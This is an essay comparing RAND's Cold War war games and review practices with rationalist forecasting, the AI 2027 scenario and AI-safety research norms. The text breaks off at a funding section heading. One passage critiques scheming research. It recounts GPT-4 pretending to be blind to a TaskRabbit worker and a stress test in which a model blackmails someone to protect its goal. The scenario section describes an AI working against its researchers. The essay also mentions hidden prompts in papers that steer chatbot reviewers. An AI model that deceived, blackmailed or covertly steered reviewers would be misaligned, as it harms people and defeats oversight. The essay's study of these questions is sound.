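Neither RAND's analysts nor the rationalists had seen the catastrophe they feared, so they had to study it indirectly. RAND's analysts acted out imaginary crises. Rationalists mostly assign probabilities to future events and later check how accurate they were, and a few have written detailed scenarios of how AI might develop.

### The mathematicians' Cold War Game

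In 1954 RAND's mathematicians designed a game about the whole Cold War. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, hoped such games would eventually test real strategies. One player would follow a proposed American strategy, the others would imitate other countries' reactions, and the outcome would predict the strategy's consequences. Emery reconstructed the 1954 game's rules and results from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

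The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, acquire foreign bases, use underground groups to organise strikes and sabotage, and fight conventional or atomic wars. They recorded their decisions with chips and pegs on a board, and everyone could see much of what the others were doing. A game lasted two weeks. Helmer wanted political experts to help build the model but not to use their intuition once play began. He thought of a player as something like "an analogue computer", which received information and produced decisions.

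The rules gave fixed losses for an attack with hydrogen bombs:

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the attacker has not been hit that year, and the target was not hit the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

A quarter of the target's effective population also had to spend the next year on emergency work. If a country was attacked several times in one year, only the worst attack counted.

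The players used these weapons readily. In one early session, the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and a third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years of imaginary time and ended when atomic war broke out. RAND recorded the 1954 sessions but had no machine that could play the recordings when Emery visited the archives, so the players' reasons remain unknown.

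RAND's social scientists thought the game's politics were absurd. The only political scientist among the players complained that it allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that the game was full of threats, bribes and intrigues, and that he had never aimed for realism in the details.

### The social scientists' version

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues in the social science division designed a rival game and gave it the same name. Experts on each region played the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could do almost anything those leaders could have done, and no rule fixed the consequences in advance.

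Each team wrote down its moves and gave them secretly to the referees, who could reject a move as unrealistic. The referees could also leak a move to the other side, in full, in part or in a misleading form. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, but the American team could try any strategy and ignore domestic politics.

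The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each. In the third, a dozen RAND staff spent half their time on the game for four weeks. Three senior State Department diplomats joined for the fourth, and all thirteen team members played almost full time for a month. Herman Kahn was one of the consultants who answered the teams' technical questions.

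Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. In one example Emery describes, the Soviet team modernised its forces but followed a "peaceful" foreign policy, which divided its opponents. The European players did not want to pay for new weapons until they were convinced that the plans for using them made sense. They also grew more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French team changed governments and commitments so often that it exasperated the Americans, as the real France did.

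W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as everyone else once they had to make the decisions.

### Did realism make the players careful?

Emery thinks the social scientists' game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions, so they felt the weight of their decisions and held back, even though nobody made an explicit moral argument. The mathematicians' game reduced mass death to percentages, so its players did not feel that weight. He argues that self-interest can't explain the difference, because it should have restrained both groups.

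The mathematicians' own table gives a reason to doubt this. If the United States makes a level 1 attack, the Soviet Union loses half its capital and 30 per cent of its people and forces. Because the Soviet Union has already been hit that year, a reply in kind falls under the less destructive level 2, and the United States loses 30 per cent of its capital and 15 per cent of its people and forces. Except at level 3, the side that struck first had the advantage, and a country could survive the war and go on playing. A player who wanted to win might therefore have attacked out of pure self-interest. The social scientists' players had no such guarantee that their country would survive.

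The two games also differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of realism. The social scientists' players were regional experts, joined in the last round by working diplomats, and their referees could block a move that seemed out of character for a government. The Soviet team had chosen a peaceful policy, which gave the others little reason to fight. The social scientists' game ran for only four rounds, two of them short trials, and the people who described its players' sense of responsibility had helped design or promote it. Emery admits that the mathematicians' players may just have been testing the limits of their own game.

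Later games provide more evidence that free role-playing absorbs people and rarely leads to nuclear war. Davison took the social scientists' method to MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Reid Pauly studied 26 games in this tradition, played between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. In a survey of 77 participants in MIT games, about 65 per cent reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement.

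But Pauly had no abstract games to compare these with. He found that players held back mostly because they feared retaliation, saw little practical use for the weapons or worried about their reputation. Senior officials and strategists were more reluctant than other players, which suggests that who played at RAND may have mattered as much as the rules. A fair test of Emery's claim would randomly assign similar people to a realistic or an abstract game, and make nuclear war equally damaging in both.

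### Forecasts that anyone can score

The rationalists' usual substitute for experience is the numerical forecast. A forecaster states a probability for an event that will clearly have happened or not by a certain date. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70 per cent and says so can expect an average score of 0.21, but would expect 0.30 if they said 100 to sound confident.

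A person's scores mean little until they have made many forecasts, so rationalists use websites that collect forecasts. On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price of a bet is taken as the group's probability. In Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, users at one point gave a 70 per cent chance that the leading AI company would earn $45 billion in 2026, and a 9 per cent chance that China's government would nationalise AI research. They also bet on whether the "mainstream narrative" about AI would shift, an example of how hard it is to write a question whose answer no one can dispute.

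People also grade each other's long-range predictions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marked the claims in a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as right, wrong or still open. It gave him no credit on AI companies' revenue, which had grown quickly but was still well below his figure.

These methods can't score a p(doom). If someone says there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, each year without a catastrophe is compatible with that number, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecast. At most, people can check how the same forecaster did on smaller questions and hope that the skill carries over.

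### The making of AI 2027

The rationalists' best-known scenario appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the project. In 2021 he had published a blog post about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check its date could take the post for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. (Scott Alexander, who runs that blog, also rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable.)

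Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. He had a strong forecasting record, and he ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme that RAND now runs. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, he said the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible while keeping it detailed. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but a story that always picks the most likely next event is also unrealistic. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. It is never the most likely outcome, but it has about a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years.

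In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research during 2026 and can do nearly all of OpenBrain's coding by early 2027. China steals the leading model. The systems then improve themselves so fast that they far surpass people at every mental task within about a year. When researchers see signs that the AI is working against them, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company does not slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write a happy ending that relied less on luck, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

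AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, also learned from table-top exercises, which resemble the social scientists' game at RAND. According to its *About Us* page, each exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from leading AI companies. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any person and China has stolen it. Most of the thirty or more runs ended with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occurred in every run, China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few runs led to a world war.

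The exercise assumes that such an AI will exist by 2027, so its results are not evidence that one will. They might show how people would react to one, but the exercise lasts only four hours, while the RAND players and diplomats spent a month on their last round. The exercises may be more useful as training. *Rehearsing the future*, a forum post that recommends them, argues that they make people practise judgment under time pressure and understand the other side's position. Goldhamer similarly hoped in 1954 that having to defend their intuitive decisions would make players think more rigorously, and he did not expect his game to test strategies.

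### How the predictions compare with events

The authors filled the early part of *AI 2027* with predictions that someone could check, and graded them in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). In August 2026 AI Futures Project graded them again. Here are some of the results:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
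| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | OpenAI reached a rate of about $20 billion |
| A value of $500 billion for that company in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months over its rivals in late 2025 | A lead of 0 to 2 months at most |
| Rapid automation of coding in early 2026 | Accurate, in the authors' view |
| A Chinese national effort that merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

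In February the authors estimated that the things they could measure were moving, on average, at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of their 15 predictions, would not dominate. This made their record look worse, since a simple average over all 15 gives 75 per cent. By August they put the speed at 70 to 90 per cent.

Some predictions were hard to grade because nobody could measure the quantity directly. The most important was how much AI speeds up AI research. In a controlled trial, programmers took longer to finish their work when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed. When the blog Second Thoughts cited the prediction's very low grade, one of the authors replied that they had mainly lowered their estimate of the 2025 starting point, not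 their estimate of how fast progress had been since then.

The authors also worked out that, if AI kept up with the scenario, by the end of 2026 it would succeed 80 per cent of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. They warned in February that this ability would become harder to measure as AI improved. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also found that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly but getting harder to measure.

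### Moving the date

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, which can be much earlier than the median, the year by which they put the chance at 50 per cent. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 25 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent and 2029 12 per cent, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news articles had compared their old most likely year with their new medians and so exaggerated the change in their forecasts.

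Their forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They defined this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because progress on coding tasks had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's date also moved because one new model impressed him so much that he lowered the level of ability he thought an automated coder would need.

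The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

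Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

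Others thought they had overreacted. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He calculated from OpenAI researchers' survey answers that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier, but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thought many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months before.

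A forecast that moves by years within months is a poor basis for planning, but it shows that the forecasters respond to evidence. The size of the last revision also showed that their model had been wrong. They admitted this and looked for the reason.

### What events can teach

RAND's analysts had much less to learn from, because no two nuclear powers fought a nuclear war, and peace is weak evidence about how dangerous the situation was. Suppose a pessimistic analyst put the chance of such a war at 1 per cent a year and an optimistic one put it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of seventy-five years without a war is 47 per cent if the pessimist is right and 93 per cent if the optimist is. By Bayes' rule, that peace only about doubles the odds in the optimist's favour. Nobody can tell from the peace alone whether RAND's advice helped to prevent a war or no country was going to start one.

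People who worry about AI get feedback every few months, as companies release new models and evaluators test them, and they can also learn from incidents. *AI 2027* predicted no more unprovoked outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors counted this as a possible miss, though users had partly prompted it.

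Some of the best evidence is secret, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

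Tests like these can show how fast AI is improving and how it behaves now, but not what a much more capable AI would do if nobody could stop it. A forecaster who is right about revenue and coding may still be wrong about that. The deadly ending of *AI 2027* depends on the goals of its imaginary AI. The authors made themselves choose one specific set, and Lifland recalled giving it a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

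## How each group checked its own work

People can grade a forecast once its date arrives, but most of the work at RAND and in the rationalist community took other forms, such as a comparison of bomber bases or an argument about what goals machines would have. This work had to be judged long before anyone could check it against events. Colleagues and Air Force officers did most of the judging at RAND, and readers of each post did it on LessWrong.

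### Memos, briefings and rivals at RAND

Work at RAND usually began with a memo. Joseph Goldsen joked that everyone in the first offices earned his keep by writing them. For a large study, RAND assembled a team from several divisions, and the team handed the detailed questions back to the divisions. In a talk from about 1955, RAND described a committee of the director, his associates and the seven division heads that continually reviewed the whole research programme.

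Ed Barlow, a RAND engineer, remembered "critical internal reviews" before any work left the building, but no pressure from management for a particular result. His recollection is among those that Digby collected, and Charles Wolf's supports it. Wolf had built a model that linked foreign aid, economic growth and election results in Asia. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, disliked foreign aid, and after the first briefing he telephoned Wolf to say something like "Shows a lot of work, Charlie." Wolf took this to mean that Collbohm was unconvinced. But Collbohm did not interfere with the review, and Princeton published the study in 1960.

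Colleagues sometimes redid a calculation from scratch. Sam Cohen, a physicist, had rough figures for the neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation, and asked Jess Marcum, the gambler, to check them. Marcum worked out his own equations, put them into a form a computer could solve, and got nearly the same answer. Cohen admitted that his method had been primitive and that the close match was luck.

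Briefings were a rougher test. Charles Carey, who summarised studies for RAND's trustees, remembered Herman Kahn in a crowded conference room, sputtering casualty figures at three times normal speed while critics fired back "like roman candles". Anyone who took a briefing outside RAND was supposed to write it down first, for the record and for a security check. Kahn avoided this by calling his talks "discussions", some of which eventually lasted three days. When the Air Force chief of staff asked to hear him, Carey secretly recorded the talk. The generals listened well into their lunch break and asked for copies. Typists made a transcript that weekend, but neither Carey nor Kahn could follow it, and Kahn asked how the generals could have understood the talk.

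The two men needed three days to write a version that made sense, and it grew into *On Thermonuclear War*. RAND's critics were quick and fierce, but Kahn was evidently funny enough as a speaker to get past them with an argument that nobody could follow on paper.

Rivalry between divisions led some staff to question work that friends might have let pass. Many of the engineers, for instance, doubted reports by Leon Goure, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, and others that the Soviet Union was far ahead in civil defence. But management could also choose between rivals. In 1964 Guy Pauker set up a project in Saigon to interview captured Vietcong. Its researchers concluded that the Vietcong were dedicated and very hard to defeat. According to Pauker, officials never took the project's briefing to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. Early in 1965 Collbohm put Goure in charge of the interviews.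 Goure reported that bombing was devastating the enemy's morale, and McNamara asked to hear from him after every trip.

Digby wrote that Collbohm had picked Goure to counter the project's claims that airpower was ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with Barlow's recollection that management wanted no particular answer, though Barlow had left RAND by then.

### What outsiders could see

RAND also invited criticism from outsiders with security clearances. When Bill Graham was studying missile defence, Collbohm suggested a series of consultants to attack Graham's ideas. The Berkeley physicists Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan came for all-day discussions, followed by John von Neumann, Arthur Raymond and several others. They were formidable reviewers, but at least two had ties to RAND, since von Neumann was a consultant there and Raymond had given it its name.

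Overlap between RAND and its reviewers also affected one of RAND's most influential pieces of work. In late 1953 RAND's Bruno Augenstein briefed a committee reviewing whether the United States could build intercontinental missiles. The session lasted nearly four hours, and the committee accepted almost everything he said. Its recommendations appeared in February 1954, two days after RAND's own report. The committee's chairman, John von Neumann, may have been the country's best judge of the question, but he was not independent of RAND.

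Air Force officers were more detached and sometimes better reviewers. Pilots objected to the flaw in Edwin Paxson's bomber study that RAND's own reviewers had let through. But officers also had interests to protect. Graham recalled that when RAND studied Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, General Curtis LeMay tried to stop the work and threatened to cancel RAND's contract. Collbohm told him to go ahead and cancel it, and RAND finished its report, which found that Polaris wasn't such a bad idea.

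In another case, a government sponsor disliked a pessimistic report by two RAND consultants on South Vietnam's programme of fortified villages and wanted to attach a two-page rebuttal to every copy. RAND refused and threatened never to work for the sponsor again. Later events proved the consultants right, but RAND had protected its independence by keeping the rebuttal from readers, who would have needed it if the consultants had been wrong.

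RAND's talk of about 1955 gives some idea of how much work reached other readers:

| Type of work | Number a year | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reports | 4 or more | The Air Staff |
| Major technical reports | 10 to 15 | Government agencies, and contractors with a need to know |
| Research memoranda | More than 180 | Technical staff and working-level officers |
| Unclassified papers | About 100 | Anyone; most appeared in professional journals |

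RAND had also published sixteen books and placed unclassified reports in forty libraries, so academics could test more of its work than its reputation for secrecy suggests. But most of the books dealt with mathematics, economics or Soviet affairs. Outsiders could check a theorem far more easily than an estimate of how many bombers would survive an attack, and such estimates mattered more to policy. RAND's papers were also less formal than its reports and did not require rigorous peer review, according to its catalogue note on one of them, *The Air Force needs a corporate planning conscience* (Simons, 1977).

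An outsider without a clearance could still examine the strategists' reasoning. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green drew on their published books and articles to argue that deterrence theorists had passed off political and moral assumptions as technical findings. His earlier article, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, criticized the United States' decision to build a force clearly able to strike first, made in the belief that the Soviet Union could not match the effort. Green called this an obvious long-run irrationality that rested on short-run calculations. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States.

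Green could make such objections without access to classified information, but RAND had already been advising the Air Force for twenty years when his book appeared.

### Posts, votes and preprints

A LessWrong post can get its first criticism within minutes. Readers vote it up or down, and votes from members with a long record of popular writing count for more. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they agree and on whether the comment was worth reading, which gives a good argument for an unpopular view some chance of being rated well. Once a year, members also review older posts and vote on which have held up, and few academic journals do anything similar.

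The weakness of the rationalists' system of comments and votes is that nobody has to take part. A short post on a lively subject may get a hundred comments while a long technical post gets three, and an author can ignore an objection without penalty. Votes also reflect what regular readers value, so they can't correct a mistake that most of those readers share. Work on the Alignment Forum has a more expert audience, but existing members decide who can join.

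Many researchers then put out a preprint, a paper posted online before any journal or conference has reviewed it, and some stop there. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities avoided the usual academic venues. According to Transformer, they tended to give him three reasons: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

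Researchers can find time to write papers, and an academic co-author can teach them how. It is more worrying if they think they already know everyone worth talking to, because a reviewer is most useful when she knows something that the author's colleagues don't. Specialists in language processing complained, for example, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored the main academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods. Krueger warned that some established academics distrusted LessWrong's users in turn, placing them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and are very sure of it.

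Some arguments against peer review are better than the excuses Krueger heard. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. By the time a paper appears, companies may have replaced the model it describes. The reviews are also often poor, because reviewing is hard, unpaid work that many academics now hand to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that would get a chatbot to write a favourable review.

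These are good reasons to publish a preprint first, as most machine-learning researchers now do, but weaker reasons to skip review afterwards, since an outside reviewer might still find a mistake.

Researchers inside AI companies face a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts and worried mostly about appearances. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish.

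### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals it isn't supposed to have, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird", admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been naming the water and the bird. Another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, seemed to produce sentences, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

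In work published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had tried to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. Fewer people heard that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

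Summerfield and colleagues also complained that many studies lacked a control. If a model blackmails someone in 20 of 100 trials when it has a goal to protect, and in 18 of 100 when it doesn't, the goal explains very little. The field had also not agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming. In one well-known study, the researchers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal, so the results revealed little about how often it would resort to blackmail elsewhere. Finally, Summerfield and colleagues objected to saying that models "want" or "understand" things, because a model may play a role convincingly without having the motives of the character it plays.

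They blamed these faults partly on the kind of closeness that Krueger's colleagues had described. A small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and people who fear rogue AI may be too ready to see it.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies replied online, welcoming the paper and agreeing with much of what it said about anecdotes, controls and vague definitions. The researcher argued, however, that controls are needed to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, but one clear failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model always behaves well. The researcher also objected to the suggestion that the blackmail study had "admitted" its artificiality in supplementary material, since it had been prominently presented as a stress test. The reply also used the actor comparison to defend the language of wanting, on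 the grounds that if a model plays a character, users deal with that character, so its apparent goals matter. Someone else added that nobody can define strategic deception without saying what the deceiver believes.

The point about single failures is correct, and a contrived test can show that a model's training has left a gap. But it can't show how often the gap matters in ordinary use, and newspaper readers are likely to take a story about a blackmailing AI as evidence of that. The exchange worked well as criticism. The critics could read the studies in full, which Green could not do with RAND's, and one of the people they criticised answered them point by point. However, the critics weren't complete outsiders, because the AI Security Institute tests models for many of the same dangers.

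### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) tried to measure how closed the AI safety field is by examining its divide from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped the links between the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in that set.

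| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Co-author links that stay within safety or within ethics | 83.1% |
| Safety researchers' links that stay within safety | 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers' links that stay within ethics | 68.2% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author connected within five steps | 16.9%, against 21.5% by chance |

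The overall figure is higher than either field's own because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' figures. For every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, stayed inside one field. If the same authors had paired up without regard to field, about 51 per cent would have.

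The divide therefore looks real, but ethics researchers are nearly as closed as safety researchers, so whatever separates the two groups is not unique to people who worry about human extinction.

The finding about bridges between the fields is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but in their detailed results they count authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 86.4 per cent of the paths still ran through the top 5 per cent of authors. A few prolific people connect most of this network however its members are labelled, so the figure is very weak evidence of a split between safety and ethics.

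The method also makes a divide easier to find. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Someone whose papers are all purely about safety can never appear as the co-author of someone whose papers are all purely about ethics. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent had keywords from both fields, which doesn't suggest two isolated groups.

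The study mostly covers the wrong people and the wrong writing to judge the rationalists. It leaves out preprints and forums, where rationalists publish much of their work, and it includes anyone at these conferences whose papers match the safety keywords, whether or not they have heard of LessWrong. The rationalists could be much more or less closed than the 73.5 per cent figure suggests. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact. A heart surgeon and a skin specialist may never write a paper together, but either can read the other's work and notice a statistical error.

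### Proposed rules

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests, such as one that would require a model to resist misuse and treat different groups of people fairly.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, goes much further. It proposes a set of eight principles under which researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, and report failures as well as successes. They would commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim and publish the critics' reports beside the paper. They would also keep a running list of what they don't know and label speculation. A reviewer would score each paper from 0 to 2 on each principle.

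Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five simpler signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and only one disclosed enough to meet his standard. None cited an independent check of its central claim. He scored the papers alone and treats the results as a pilot for a study of at least thirty papers. The lack of independent checks is also weaker evidence of poor practice than it seems, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Looking for replications two years after publication would be fairer.

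Navaie's code also lets researchers withhold material if they list it, give their reasons, explain how someone could get access, and say when they would reconsider. Under that rule, MIRI could still have kept its research private from 2018, but it would have had to offer some outsiders a way to see it.

The main obstacle is that a hostile replication takes skilled people away from other work, and an organisation that follows the code when its rivals don't will publish more slowly than they do. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel, "We can't be standing around writing." Funders could pay for replications and make them a condition of large grants. As a smaller first step, two organisations that disagree could each give the other an important result to try to refute, much as Marcum redid Cohen's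 calculations, although Marcum and Cohen were friends.

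## Air Force contracts and private donors

Neither group could have supported itself by selling its work to ordinary customers. RAND depended for years on one broad Air Force contract. The rationalists and the AI safety groups connected with them have depended mostly on gifts from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Some of those fortunes now consist of shares in AI companies.

### What the Air Force bought

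Unlike most military contractors, which had to deliver a particular product, RAND had only to study "the broad subject of air warfare" and recommend "preferred" methods and equipment. This wording came from General Curtis LeMay's office in 1946. In its talk of about 1955, RAND explained that it and the Air Force used "preferred" as an economist would, to mean whatever gave the most capability for a given amount of money. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* adds that General Arnold made sure RAND could start research on its own initiative.

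Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, chaired RAND's board for much of the 1960s. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he said that the Air Force had funded RAND "almost exclusively" for many years. By his time RAND usually discussed a proposed study with the Air Force first, and he couldn't remember the Air Force ever forbidding one.

Hounshell also calls the Air Force RAND's principal supporter until 1962, but neither he nor Stanton gives a percentage for any year. In 1966, Time's *Top Hand at Rand*, an article about Frank Collbohm's coming retirement, reported that he had put 95 per cent of RAND's "brainpower" into military research. The Air Force's own share was probably smaller, because RAND also worked for the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists, and the secrecy that came with its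 money gradually cut them off from their colleagues.

RAND's other early patron was the Ford Foundation. When RAND left Douglas Aircraft in 1948, Ford gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could broaden its research. This was a small sum beside the $10 million that Arnold had pledged at the start, but it helped RAND put up its own building. (Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who chaired RAND's board, became president of the Ford Foundation in 1953.)

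The Air Force could usually influence what RAND studied without giving orders. Its predecessor, the Army Air Forces, commissioned the 1946 satellite report because it did not want to fall behind the Navy, which had its own plans for space. In the 1950s the Air Force asked RAND to study logistics. RAND replied that it knew almost nothing about the subject and suggested another organisation, but the Air Force insisted and RAND set up a programme.

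At about the same time, Air Staff agencies sent RAND a list of long-range problems they thought it should study. Most were already on RAND's programme. RAND cited this overlap as evidence that it understood its client's needs. The overlap could equally mean that after eight or nine years RAND's analysts had learned to ask the questions an Air Force officer would ask.

### Quarrels with the client

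The Air Force depended on RAND too. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and its secretary, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein RAND in. Hounshell quotes a letter in which Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, described his meeting with Collbohm in April 1962. Collbohm talked for more than an hour and would not compromise. He said RAND would close immediately unless the Air Force gave it what it wanted. Golden accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

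RAND's economists also criticised Air Force policy in public. Some officers wanted to save time by ordering factory tools for a weapon while engineers were still designing it. With Collbohm's encouragement, Burton Klein and a few colleagues made case studies of how new weapons had developed. They concluded that nobody could plan research in such detail. In 1958 Klein wrote in *Fortune* that too much direction from above was crippling military research.

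Klein's article did less damage to RAND's relationship with the Air Force than some of his colleagues did by going to work at the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, hired Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, to run the Pentagon's budget, and brought in other RAND analysts. They introduced budgeting methods that RAND had developed for the Air Force and the Air Force had rejected. McNamara's office also paid RAND for research, which often contradicted what the Air Force wanted. LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, was fighting McNamara for a new bomber, the B-70. As he saw it, the Air Force had spent fifteen years training the people who were now helping to cut its programmes.

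Hounshell thinks this alienated the Air Force, which began to build up its own staff of analysts. RAND looked for other customers. On 14 July 1966, according to Grantome's record of a grant for Jardini's dissertation, the trustees took the decisive vote to end RAND's exclusive focus on military work. Funding cuts as the Vietnam War wound down and the Pentagon Papers scandal later added to the pressure to diversify, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. By the late 1970s domestic research brought in about as much money as national security work. Then President Reagan increased military spending, and the military share of RAND's budget rose to about 80 per cent.

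Stanton had expected trouble of this kind, because he thought somebody in a group of very bright people was bound to offend the military. He therefore asked the Pentagon to pay a little extra on each job, so that RAND could save enough to survive for a year without government money.

### Gifts from technology fortunes

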